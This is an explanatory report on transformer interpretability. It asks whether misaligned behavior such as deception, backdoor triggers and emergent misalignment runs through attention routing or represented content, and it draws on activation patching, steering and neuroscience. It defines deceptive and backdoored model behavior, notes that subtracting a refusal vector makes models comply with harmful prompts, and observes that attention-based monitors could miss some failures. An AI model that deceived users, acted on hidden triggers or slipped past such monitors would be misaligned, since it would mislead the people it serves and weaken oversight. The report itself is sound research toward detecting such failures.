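# Is Misaligned Behavior in Transformers Carried by Information Routing or by Represented Content?

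## What an attention head reads and what it writes

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It turns a text into a sequence of vectors, one for each position, and updates them layer by layer to predict what comes next. Information passes from one position to another only through attention heads. Each head reads from selected earlier positions and writes something derived from them at the current position. When a model deceives its users or responds to a hidden trigger, the cause may lie in where its heads read or in the information they pass on. This difference matters in practice because a monitor built on attention patterns would miss a failure that leaves those patterns unchanged.

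In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave models from four open families factual questions with four answer options. They kept the questions that the models answered correctly, then inserted a passage arguing for one wrong answer before the options. On many questions, the model switched to that answer. The weights were the same in both runs, so the model had not lost the ability to answer. A head that had read from the correct option may now have read from the wrong one. Or it may have read from the same place but received a different vector, because the passage had changed how earlier layers processed the option. For this task, the results of swapping attention patterns between the two runs mainly support the first explanation.

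### What counts as misaligned behavior

Misaligned behavior here means potentially harmful conduct that goes against what a model's developers and users intend. One form is deception, in which a model misleads someone about what it has done or what its information indicates. Another is a backdoor, a behavior trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A third is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned (trained further) on a narrow set of bad examples behaves harmfully across many unrelated topics, as if it had taken on a different character.

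Many experiments use refusal and yielding to persuasion as stand-ins for these behaviors because both are easy to measure. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, score refusal by the share of 100 harmful test prompts that the model answers instead of refusing. A persuasion test needs only the probability that the model assigns to a single letter from A to D, but there is no comparable number for a lie that runs over several paragraphs.

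The stand-ins differ somewhat from actual misaligned behavior. Developers want models to refuse harmful requests, so refusal experiments show how a safeguard works or fails. A model that gives in to a bad argument has made a mistake, but nothing suggests it is hiding anything. Refusal can mislead even as a measure of control over content. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) tested Chinese-made models on politically sensitive questions and found that one model family's refusal rate fell from 25% to zero over three generations, while its answers moved to the top of a scale measuring slant toward the official narrative.

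### The mathematics of one head

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the description of attention that most later work uses. A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a vector. That vector begins the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every later component adds its output. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 heads, the vector has 768 numbers. Besides the heads, each layer has an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on one position at a time. Leaving out a rescaling step, layer $\ell$ updates position $i$ like this:

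$$x_i^{(\ell)} = x_i^{(\ell-1)} + \sum_h o_i^{(\ell,h)} + m_i^{(\ell)}$$

Here $o_i^{(\ell,h)}$ is the output of head $h$ and $m_i^{(\ell)}$ the output of the MLP. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into logits, one score for each possible next token.

Inside a head, three matrices turn the residual stream into queries, keys and values: $q_i = W_Q x_i$, $k_j = W_K x_j$ and $v_j = W_V x_j$. The head compares the query at the current position $i$ with the key at each position $j$ up to and including $i$. A softmax then converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

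$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{j' \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_{j'} / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

The number $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. These weights are the head's attention pattern. To produce its output, the head takes the weighted sum of the values and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_O$:

$$o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

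The query and key matrices appear only in the first formula, and only as the product $W_Q^\top W_K$, called the QK circuit, which determines where the head reads. The value and output matrices appear only in the second, as the product $W_O W_V$, called the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes from the positions it reads. Attention routing means how the attention pattern selects source positions. Represented content means the information in the vectors themselves, which values, head outputs and MLP outputs pass on.

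Elhage and colleagues call a head's choice of positions "completely separable" from the information it moves between them. They support this with a thought experiment in which a model is run once to record every attention pattern, then run again with those patterns held fixed. If the model has attention but no MLPs, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, so all of the model's nonlinearity comes from the attention patterns.

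Some heads in large models divide the work just as cleanly. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model from Anthropic, using features, which are directions in the model's activations that researchers can label by what activates them. One head helps with rhyming verse. At the end of the word "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream", because its query matches an "-ea" sound at the end of a line and the key at that line break records an "ee" sound just before. Its output is much simpler, a copy of the line break. Another head helps pick answers to multiple-choice questions. Its QK circuit was complex, but in every example the team checked, its OV circuit copied whatever was at the attended position.

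A head's output alone is not enough to tell whether its attention weights or the values it reads have changed. Suppose a head reads two positions with values (1, 0) and (0, 1) and weights them 0.9 and 0.1, so the sum is (0.9, 0.1). Reversing the weights changes the sum to (0.1, 0.9), and so does keeping the original weights and swapping the values.

*Legible-by-Construction* (2026) points out that attention patterns are also easier to inspect than values. Anyone can plot a pattern, while a value is a dense vector whose individual numbers need not correspond to anything a person could name. But a plotted pattern shows only which position a head reads. A tutorial for TransformerLens, a software library for this kind of research, warns against assuming that the head reads that position because of the token there. For example, a head may attend to the full stop at the end of a sentence because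 that position holds a summary of the sentence.

One head's output is part of a later head's input, which complicates the split between routing and content. If the later head reads that output through its value matrix, the two heads move information in two steps. If it reads the output through its query or key matrix, content written by the first head changes where the later head reads. Elhage and colleagues found small models that continue repeated text in this second way. At each position, one head writes which token came before. A later head's keys include that information, so the head can find the position just after an earlier copy of the current token and copy the token there.

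Luger and colleagues traced one head's attention in a text about a trip to Zambia. The head, which tends to link mismatched places, attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had read features for Zambia from the name of a Zambian nonprofit and written them at that "a". When the team replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

The question of routing or content therefore has a definite answer only for a particular head and layer. If the weights are fixed, a head's attention pattern can differ between two runs only if the vectors it compares differ, so any change in routing follows an earlier change in content. Fine-tuning, however, can change routing directly by altering the QK matrices.

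### Swapping activations between runs

Activation patching is the main tool for telling the two halves apart. It replaces an internal activation in one run with its value from another run to measure that activation's causal effect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the method with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, replaces one activation with its saved value, and checks whether the output moves from Rome toward Paris. Repeating this for many components shows which ones process information about the landmark.

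Moving an activation from a run with the behavior into a run without it tests whether that activation is sufficient to produce the behavior, and the opposite swap tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results. For example, if either of two heads could produce the behavior alone, removing one of them has no effect.

For an attention head there are three things to swap. In this table, a star marks quantities from the saved run:

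| Patch | Output of the head afterwards |
|---|---|
| Whole-head | $W_O \sum_j A^*_{ij} v^*_j$ |
| Pattern-only | $W_O \sum_j A^*_{ij} v_j$ |
| Value-only | $W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v^*_j$ |

Whole-head patching can show that a head matters, but it cannot show whether the pattern or the values were responsible, because it replaces both together. Patching only the pattern or only the values can show this, although the two effects may not add up to the whole-head effect. Some studies patch even smaller parts of the computation. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, recomputes a head's attention scores for image tokens using the saved run's keys and the current run's query.

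The TransformerLens tutorial runs all three patches on one small task. GPT-2 small reads "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" and should continue with "Mary". In the altered prompt Mary gives the bag, so the right answer becomes "John". Over eight such prompts, the logit of the original answer exceeds that of the other name by 3.55 on average. On the altered prompts, the average gap is the same size but favors the other name. Whole-head patching picks out heads in early, middle and late layers. Only the middle heads matter in value-only patching, and only the early and late heads matter in pattern-only patching. The tutorial suggests that early heads detect the repeated name, middle heads carry this information to the final position, and late heads use it to attend to the other name and copy it. If that is right, a single easy task depends on content in one layer and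 on attention routing a few layers later.

Patching can understate a head's importance. When researchers disable one of the late heads that copy the name, a backup head takes over part of its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) also point out, in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, that an effect measured by patching one head at a time may not hold once another head has changed. When they tested this on the same naming task in GPT-2 small, changing an earlier head altered the effect of a later one by only about 2.6% of its usual size in the median run. They treat the result as exploratory, and the change may be larger in other circuits.

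### Probes and steering vectors

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations, such as whether a prompt is politically sensitive. High accuracy on the training prompts is very weak evidence that the model represents the property. Frank trained probes on 48 prompts in a model whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and the probes separated sensitive from ordinary prompts perfectly. Probes trained to separate food from technology prompts, or to fit randomly shuffled labels, did just as well. A harder test is to train the probe on five sensitive topics and try it on a sixth. In eight models, the probe at the best layer scored between 93.8% and 100% on this test, which is good evidence that those models represent political sensitivity in general. A probe cannot show whether any later component uses the information.

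Steering does test for an effect. A steering vector $s$ is a direction that researchers add to the residual stream during a run:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \alpha s$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. To get a vector for refusal, Cheng and colleagues average a model's activations over 128 harmful prompts and subtract the average over 128 harmless ones. Adding this vector makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model comply with harmful ones. A direction used in the same way to steer a character trait, such as malice, is called a persona direction.

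Adding a steering vector to the residual stream could change behavior by redirecting attention, since queries and keys are computed from that stream. The vector could also act through the values and the MLPs, which read the same stream. Successful steering therefore doesn't establish that represented content carries the behavior, even though the intervention adds content. A second steered run, with the attention patterns held at their unsteered values, would test whether the effect depends on redirected attention.

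### Policy routing and the MLPs

Frank uses "routing" in a different sense, to mean the learned link from a detected concept to a type of response. This report calls this link policy routing to distinguish it from attention routing. When asked in Chinese about Tiananmen Square, one of Frank's models produced propaganda, another gave the facts, a third made things up, and a fourth changed the subject. Probes could pick out the sensitive questions in all four models, but the models differed in what they did next.

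Policy routing is a function, and Frank does not tie it to any one part of the network. Attention patterns, OV circuits or MLPs could carry it out. In a follow-up, *How Alignment Routes* (2026), Frank looks for the components behind refusal and finds a few heads that help trigger and strengthen it. Those experiments swap whole head activations, so they are evidence about which heads take part in policy routing, but they do not show whether the heads do so through attention routing.

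A standard transformer also has MLPs, which hold about two thirds of its parameters. Elhage and colleagues mostly studied models without MLPs and called the omission a major weakness. Frank attributes to MLPs about 23% of the direct push toward refusal in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. An MLP can also rewrite the vector at an earlier position before a head reads it, which changes what the head passes on even though its OV matrices stay the same. If an experiment rules out attention routing, the content may still have come from an OV circuit or an MLP, and determining which requires another experiment.

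## Whether reading and writing can be scored separately

We may not be able to settle the title question by measuring what share of a misaligned behavior comes from attention routing and what share from represented content. Even for a single head, those shares may not be uniquely defined. A head multiplies attention weights by values, and if both change between two runs, there is more than one way to divide the change in their product. Similarly, if a shop raises its prices and also sells more goods, there is more than one way to calculate how much of the extra revenue came from the higher prices.

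### Splitting the change in one head's output

Let $A_{ij}$ and $v_j$ be a head's attention weights and values in a clean run, and let a star mark the same quantities in a run with the misaligned behavior. Writing $\Delta A_{ij} = A^*_{ij} - A_{ij}$ and $\Delta v_j = v^*_j - v_j$, the change in the head's output is

$$o^*_i - o_i = W_O \sum_j \Delta A_{ij}\, v_j \;+\; W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, \Delta v_j \;+\; W_O \sum_j \Delta A_{ij}\, \Delta v_j$$

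The first sum is the pattern term, which is what pattern-only patching adds to the clean run. The second is the value term, which value-only patching adds. The third is an interaction term, which can be nonzero only if both the weights and the values have changed.

Suppose a head reads two sources, and some direction in its output makes a harmful response more likely. In the clean run, the sources' values along that direction are 0 and 1, and the head gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1. In the misaligned run, the values are 0 and 2 and the weights are 0.4 and 0.6. There are four possible combinations, with these outputs along the harmful direction:

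| | Clean values (0, 1) | Misaligned values (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean attention (0.9, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Misaligned attention (0.4, 0.6) | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The output rises by 1.1 in total. Changing the pattern alone adds 0.5 and changing the values alone adds 0.1, which leaves 0.5 for the interaction. If the experimenter swaps the pattern first, routing's share is 0.5 of the 1.1, or 45%. If the experimenter swaps the values first, swapping the pattern then raises the output from 0.2 to 1.2, and routing's share is 91%. Averaging the two orders gives 68%, but splitting the interaction equally is only a convention.

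The interaction is zero if every value shifts by the same amount, because the total weight that some positions gain equals the total that others lose. If both values in the example had risen by 1, to (1, 2), the change in pattern would have added 0.5 and the change in values 1.0, with no interaction. A large interaction means that attention moved toward or away from the positions whose values changed most. A backdoor trigger could cause this by changing the vector at some position and also drawing attention there.

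Patching whole heads has the same problem. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the total effect of changing a prompt is the sum of the effect through the chosen component alone, the effect through everything that bypasses it, and an interaction. Inserting the component's activation into the baseline run measures only the effect through the component, while removing it from the run with the behavior measures that effect plus the interaction.

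Inserting a head's output and removing it can give very different measures of the head's effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues used the task in which GPT-2 small has to name the person who receives the bag. One head that copies the right name adds about 2.58 to that name's lead when inserted into a run on a prompt with no repeated name, but removing it from a normal run lowers the lead by only 0.29. Heads that help detect the repeated name have almost no effect when inserted alone but a clear effect when removed. These results are for whole heads, but an experimenter who swaps only attention patterns will also have to choose between inserting and removing them.

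### When one head's content becomes another head's routing

A second difficulty is that what one head writes can change where a later head reads, as in the Zambia example. To see how this enters the attention score, split the residual stream at each position into an earlier head's output $o$ and everything else, $r$. Leaving out scaling, and writing $M$ for the later head's QK circuit $W_Q^\top W_K$, its attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

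$$(r_i + o_i)^\top M\, (r_j + o_j) = r_i^\top M r_j + o_i^\top M r_j + r_i^\top M o_j + o_i^\top M o_j$$

The term $o_i^\top M r_j$ is query composition, in which the earlier head changes the later head's query. The term $r_i^\top M o_j$ is key composition, in which the earlier head changes how well an earlier position matches that query. The last term has the earlier head's output on both sides. If the later head instead reads $o_j$ through its value matrix (value composition), the two heads act like a single head whose attention pattern is the product of their patterns.

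Patching only the earlier head's values can therefore change behavior entirely by changing the later head's attention pattern. In that case the earlier head's content does matter, but it would be wrong to conclude that routing doesn't matter.

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced a case in which one piece of information serves both roles. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. In one story, Bob fills his with beer, then Carla fills hers with coffee. When asked what Carla believes her container holds, the model answers "coffee".

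The team calls the mechanism a lookback. It uses two copies of some reference information. One, the address, sits at an earlier position alongside the payload, which is the information the model will need. The other, the pointer, goes to a later position. A head at the later position forms its query from the pointer and its keys from the addresses, so it attends to the position with the matching address, and its OV circuit brings the payload forward.

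The model answers the question about Carla with two lookbacks. The reference information consists of ordering IDs, which encode whether a character, container or drink came first or second. In the first lookback, the IDs of Carla and her container act as pointer and address, and the payload is the ID of her drink, meaning "second". In the second lookback, that drink ID is the pointer that directs attention to the second drink in the story, and the payload is the word "coffee". The model therefore retrieves the drink ID as content, then uses it a few layers later to determine where to read.

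To test this account, the team patched the residual stream at the final position from a run on another story into the run on the original one. The other story reversed the order of the characters and used different drinks, and its correct answer was tea. With a patch after layer 56, the model answered tea in all 80 cases, so by then the vector held the answer itself. With a patch anywhere between layers 34 and 52, the model answered beer. Beer was the wrong answer to the original story and did not appear in the other one, so the patched vector must have carried something like "first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story. This is indirect evidence about routing, because the team swapped whole residual-stream vectors and not attention weights, but it is hard to see how else the model could have arrived at beer.

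Another of their experiments shows that patching one set of positions at a time can easily miss such a mechanism. Some stories include a sentence saying whether one character can see what the other is doing. When the character cannot see, the model answers "unknown". The team patched activations into these stories from versions in which the character can see. Patching the positions of that sentence changed the answer only up to about layer 23, and patching the question and answer positions changed it only after layer 31. Between those layers, the answer changed only when both sets were patched together. Prakash and colleagues think that each patch alone updates either the address or the pointer, so the two no longer match. Someone who tried only single patches at layer 27 would have concluded that neither set of positions mattered.

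### Tracing why a head attended where it did

Attribution graphs show how features influenced one another and the output on a given prompt. Anthropic's original method freezes the attention patterns at the values they took on that prompt. This makes the influence of one feature on another linear, so influences can be added up, but it also hides the causes of routing. In the two-source example, a graph of the misaligned run would trace all of the 1.2 to the second source's value. If another feature had raised that source's weight from 0.1 to 0.6 by changing the head's query, the graph would show no connection from that feature, even though the output would have been 0.2 without that feature.

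Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, wrote that for many prompts this gap makes the graphs useless, and set out to fill it. They describe the residual stream at each position as a sum of features, where feature $f$ has direction $d_f$ and activation $a_f$. The attention score then becomes a sum over pairs of features, one at the reading position $i$ and one at the source position $j$:

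$$\text{score}_{ij} = \sum_{f,g} a_f(i)\, a_g(j)\; d_f^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_g \;+\; \text{bias and error terms}$$

The largest terms show which combinations of features drew the head's attention. The method also calculates how much each head contributed to each connection in the graph.

One test prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with a second "Aunt", which Claude Haiku 3.5 completes with "Sally". The older graph traced the answer to the earlier word "Sally" but did not explain why the model read from there. The new method showed that the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The team then removed the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally" from only the input to those heads' QK circuits. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and offered generic aunt names instead. Because the edit did not change the values those heads read from "Sally", this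 is good evidence that routing carries the behavior.

A question about bananas gave a more mixed result. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when the color is red. Both answers draw much of their input from similar features at the word "banana", but different heads carry it. One group of heads attends to "banana" when the color fits and writes a signal that the property is plausible, while another attends to it when the color does not fit and writes a signal that the statement is discordant. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries made the second group attend to "banana" instead of the first and flipped the answer to "No". The attention patterns determine which group reads the word, but the answer comes from what that group's OV circuits write. None of the team's examples involves misaligned behavior, but if heads like these took part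 in a model's false statements, asking whether routing or content was responsible would be a poor question.

The method explains attention scores but not the final weights, which also depend on the scores of all the other positions. A feature can therefore increase attention to one position by lowering the score of another. Kamath and colleagues can see such effects by inspecting individual cases but have no automatic way to find them. Franco and Crovella, in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, account for the other positions by subtracting their average score from the position's own. The difference is always positive when a position gets more than an equal share of the head's attention. They then search for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace those components write to, without which the head would not have attended to that position.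 The subspaces they find have few dimensions, and intervening on them changes how well the model performs its task. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) refines the method and reports that the signals it finds can often be summed up in a short phrase.

### Attention behavior spread over several heads

A model may spread one attention behavior over several heads, although the discussion so far has treated the head as a natural unit. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained replacements for the attention layers of Pythia-160M, a small open model with 12 heads per layer. Each replacement layer has about 6,000 simple units, each of which writes in a single direction, and only 64 are active at any position. They then counted how many of the original heads were needed to account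 for 90% of each unit. About half of the units needed only one head, about a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more.

These proportions may partly reflect how the team trained the replacement, but another method gave a similar result. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues studied an 18-layer model, comparing attention features that could draw on any mixture of heads in a layer with features tied to one head each. The single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. They also found weaker evidence that where a feature reads and what it moves are coupled. If so, scoring the two separately may not match the units the model actually uses. They describe all these results as preliminary.

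*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) provides more direct causal evidence, though from a four-layer model with only 67 million parameters. Its method splits the model's weight matrices into simple pieces that can span several heads. One piece of a query matrix helps heads attend to recent tokens. Removing it sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly, while removing other pieces of that matrix had no visible effect on the average attention pattern. One head in this layer puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so a study of single heads might well have attributed the whole behavior to it. The heads' OV circuits seem to read mostly different information from the recent tokens, so several heads share a rule for where to read but differ in what they pass on.

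Some of this spreading may be avoidable. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compared ordinary GPT-2 with a version trained to use sparse attention. On average over ten attribution graphs, the sparse version needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of reading and source positions to account for 90% of the measured influence. Sparse training does not help with the dense models that most experiments study.

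Routing may carry the behavior through several heads even if swapping one head's pattern has no effect. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to edit roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to get the full effect. They needed fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the remaining heads, probably because those heads had been compensating.

An experimenter also cannot add up the results for single heads or groups. On the GPT-2 naming task, Vaidvanathan and colleagues disabled the 26 heads that researchers had identified as the task's circuit, and the right name's lead over the wrong one fell by 4.75. Disabling all 144 heads reduced it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is working but push toward the wrong name when it is not.

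### Versions of the question that an experiment can answer

An experiment can still give a definite answer if the question specifies what to swap, at which layer and against which baseline. For the two-source head, there are four basic tests:

| Question | Swap | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| How far is the misaligned pattern sufficient? | Put it into the clean run | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| How far is it necessary? | Put the clean pattern into the misaligned run | 1.2 to 0.2 |
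| How far are the misaligned values sufficient? | Put them into the clean run | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| How far are they necessary? | Put the clean values into the misaligned run | 1.2 to 0.6 |

Whether these changes alter behavior depends on how large the head's output must be to produce the harmful response. If the response appears only when the output exceeds 1, the misaligned pattern and the changed values are both necessary, and neither is sufficient alone. If the threshold is 0.5, the misaligned pattern is necessary and sufficient, and the changed values make no difference. Researchers who record only whether the model misbehaved could reach either conclusion about the same head.

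The layer matters because information can play different roles at different layers. In the belief-tracking experiments, a patch at the final position in layer 40 changed where later heads read, while one in layer 60 supplied the answer. Content can therefore be sufficient at one layer even if routing is necessary at a later one.

The choice of baseline can completely change routing's share. If the baseline prompt in the two-source example had contained the value of 2, only the attention would have differed between the runs, and routing's share would have been 100%. If the baseline had instead matched the misaligned run's attention, routing's share would have been zero.

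The interaction is small when the two prompts are very similar, because neither the component nor the rest of the network changes much. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues changed one word from singular to plural, ranking GPT-2 small's heads by insertion and by removal gave almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.996. On the naming task, with a baseline that had no repeated name, the correlation was 0.51, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15.

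But a close baseline can hide part of the mechanism. When the baseline swapped the two names, it still contained a repeated name, and four heads that help detect the repetition dropped out of the top 26. One of them had ranked second when the baseline had no repeated name. For a backdoored model, the baseline could be the same prompt without the trigger, or the same prompt given to the model before backdoor training. The second comparison would also pick up any changes training made to the QK matrices.

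## Routing and representation in studies of the brain

Neuroscientists have long debated a similar question about brains. An animal can act on a sight or sound in one situation and ignore it in another, even when the same signal reaches its eyes or ears. The brain may change which signals pass from one area to the next, or neurons within an area may represent the signal differently while the connections between areas stay the same. Animal experiments can test this with closely matched conditions, because the experimenter can show the same picture twice and change only which part of it the animal has to watch.

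### Timing as a gate

The best-known proposal on the routing side is communication through coherence, from the neuroscientist Pascal Fries. Groups of neurons often fire in rhythm, and two groups are coherent at some frequency if their rhythms keep a steady relation to each other. In *Rhythms for Cognition* (2015), Fries argues that this relation determines how strongly one group affects another.

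The mechanism depends on gamma rhythms of 30 to 90 cycles per second. In each cycle, input easily excites the neurons for a short period, then inhibition makes them hard to excite for a longer one. Suppose two groups of neurons in a visual area represent different objects and send signals to the same receiving group. When the animal attends to one object, the group representing it synchronizes more strongly and at a higher gamma frequency. Its bursts then set the rhythm of the receiving group, so they keep arriving when the receiving neurons are excitable. Bursts from the other group mostly arrive during inhibition and have little effect. Fries also writes that slower influences, at 8 to 20 cycles per second and mostly from higher areas to lower ones, control the gamma influences, and that attention itself samples objects seven or eight times a second.

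The anatomical connections stay the same throughout, so timing plays roughly the role that attention weights play in a transformer. But even this account isn't purely about routing, because the selection begins with a change in the sending neurons, which synchronize differently when the animal attends to the object they represent.

Much of the support comes from experiments that measured brain rhythms while animals did a task. *Enhanced behavioral performance through interareal gamma and beta synchronization* cites work on primates in which gamma influences were stronger from lower visual areas to higher ones, while influences in the slower beta rhythm were stronger from higher areas to lower ones. Other studies link these rhythms to behavior. *Attentional selection and communication through coherence* calls such evidence circumstantial and notes that definitive causal evidence is still missing.

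Schneider, Broggini and colleagues (2021), in *A mechanism for inter-areal coherence through communication*, argue that the causal order may be the reverse. When neurons in area A fire, they produce synaptic input both locally and in area B. Electrodes in the two areas then pick up traces of the same activity, so the two signals are coherent even if B's neurons never fire in response. One simplified formula captures the argument. Let the signal in A be $s$ and the signal in B be $ws + n$, where $w$ is the strength of the connection and $n$ is unrelated activity in B. If $P$ and $N$ are the power of $s$ and $n$ at some frequency, the coherence at that frequency is

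$$C = \frac{w^2 P}{w^2 P + N}$$

With $w = 0.5$ and $N = 1$, raising the power in A from 1 to 4 raises the coherence from 0.2 to 0.5, although the connection has not changed. The formula also does not depend on what B's neurons do with the input. *Coherence turned upside down*, a Max Planck Society article about this work, compares coherence to a shout across a street, which reaches the other side whether or not anyone there understands it.

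Schneider and colleagues tested the idea with simulations and with optogenetics, a technique for controlling neurons with light. Both suggested that coherence comes mainly from incoming synaptic input rather than from entrained firing in the receiving area. Coherence measurements therefore support Fries's account much less than they seemed to, although timing may still have an effect.

Later work has mostly made coherence look less informative. Attention raises coherence between areas, but it also shifts the frequency of gamma rhythms in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. In simulations from *Attentional modulation of inter-areal coherence explained by frequency shifts* (Dowdall, Schneider and Vinck, 2023), the sending area's peak frequency largely determined how much coherence changed. *Hippocampal-prefrontal communication subspaces align with behavioral and network patterns* reports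 recordings from two brain regions in rats doing a spatial memory task. The power of the slower theta rhythm predicted the regions' shared activity better than theta coherence did, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

The dispute is still open. *Top-down and bottom-up interactions rely on nested brain oscillations*, a study that used magnetic stimulation on human volunteers, accepts that coherence may result from communication but keeps a role for shifts in the timing of rhythms. In April 2026, Madan Mohan, Varley and colleagues wrote in *Evaluating oscillatory mechanisms underlying flexible neural communication in the human brain* that a lack of empirical validation had hampered consensus.

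### How a fixed readout can act as a gate

Work by João Semedo and colleagues (2019) on V1 and V2, two closely connected visual areas, suggests that a brain area can also control what it passes on without any change in timing or connections. Neurons respond slightly differently each time an animal sees the same image, and the team asked how much of this fluctuation in V1 shows up in V2 (Simons Foundation, *Brain Areas May Use “Subspace” Communication to Talk to One Another*).

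They treated the activity of the recorded V1 neurons as a vector $x$ and predicted the V2 activity $y$ with a linear model whose matrix has low rank:

$$y \approx Bx, \qquad B = C D^\top$$

If $D$ has $k$ columns, the model first reduces $x$ to $k$ numbers. Any change in $x$ orthogonal to those columns leaves the prediction for V2 unchanged. A small $k$ was enough, and the team named the corresponding directions in V1 a communication subspace. These directions were not the ones in which V1 activity varied most. When the team predicted one set of V1 neurons from another, they found no such restriction.

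Even if every V1 neuron connected to V2, the combination of weights could still produce this restriction. Suppose a receiving neuron adds the activity of one sending neuron and subtracts that of another. If a stimulus of strength $s$ raises both senders by $s$, the receiver's input does not change. If the same stimulus instead raises the first by $s$ and lowers the second by $s$, the input changes by $2s$. With equal noise, someone recording both senders could work out $s$ equally well in either case. A change in how the first area represents a signal can therefore determine whether the signal reaches the second area, without any change in the synapses.

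Adam Kohn, who co-led the V1 and V2 study, suggests that the brain could couple two areas more or less strongly by producing more or less activity in the communication subspace. This would presumably be quicker than adjusting synapses. The study did not test this, since it looked at fluctuations rather than a task. It was also correlational, so V1 and V2 may share some fluctuations because a third area drives both.

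It is also unclear whether the readout stays fixed. Semedo's thesis, *Inter-Area Communication in the Brain* (2018), reports that interactions between V1 and V2 changed rapidly with the stimulus context. *Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas* (Javadzadeh and Hofer, 2022) reports causal evidence of rapid change in mice, obtained by briefly silencing either V1 or LM, a higher visual area, while recording from the other. Each area reliably influenced the other, but the influence moved to different groups of neurons within a tenth of a second.

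LM's influence on V1 changed even faster when the picture predicted a reward. This influence altered the geometry of V1 activity, meaning how the responses of the whole population relate to one another, and this affected how V1 encoded the picture. A signal from one area changed the representation in another, much as one attention head can change what a later head reads.

Coherence and communication subspaces may also be two measurements of one process. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* presents a model in which surrounding activity scales each neuron's response. In this model, V1 and V2 communicate best at the frequencies where they are most coherent, and the communication subspace has the fewest dimensions at those frequencies. All these quantities come from the same matrix of shared activity. If the model is right, evidence for a subspace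 does not count against a role for rhythms.

### What attention changes in a monkey's brain

Ruff and Cohen's *Simultaneous multi-area recordings suggest that attention improves performance by reshaping stimulus representations* (2019) is the most direct attempt to separate a change of readout from a change of representation. Two monkeys watched a pair of flashing patterns and had to look toward whichever one changed its direction of motion. A cue indicated which pattern was more likely to change. Probes recorded several dozen neurons in MT, a visual area that encodes motion, and in the superior colliculus, which helps control gaze and make decisions. One pattern was in the region of space that both sets of neurons respond to, and the other was on the opposite side.

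Attention might improve the information in MT, or it might change how later neurons use it. To test both ideas, Ruff and Cohen fitted three linear decoders, which assign a weight to each neuron, to the MT activity. The first distinguished the original stimulus from the changed one, the second predicted whether the monkey would move its eyes, and the third predicted activity in the superior colliculus. Attention had no significant effect on the first decoder's performance, so MT seems to have held about as much information about the stimulus with or without attention. But attention had a larger effect on how much of that information the other two decoders captured.

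This could mean that the weights had changed, or that different activity had passed through the same weights. Ruff and Cohen therefore combined the weights from each condition with the activity from the other. Activity from attended trials combined with weights fitted to unattended trials gave more information about the stimulus than the reverse combination. They conclude that attention reshapes the representation so that a relatively fixed readout picks up more of the relevant information. They found a similar pattern in recordings from V4, another visual area.

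To find which part of the activity was responsible for the improvement, they combined the average firing rates from unattended trials with the trial-to-trial variation from attended ones. This artificial mixture reproduced the whole improvement without any change in the average response to the stimulus. Attention therefore probably helps by altering the noise in the directions that the readout uses.

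This is good evidence that a change in representation can produce effects that many neuroscientists had attributed to a change in readout. But the swap was a calculation on recorded activity, and nobody put the swapped activity back into a monkey to see how the monkey would behave. The decoder weights are also not unique, because MT neurons are correlated with one another. Ruff and Cohen could test whether the old weights still worked, but they could not observe the real synaptic weights.

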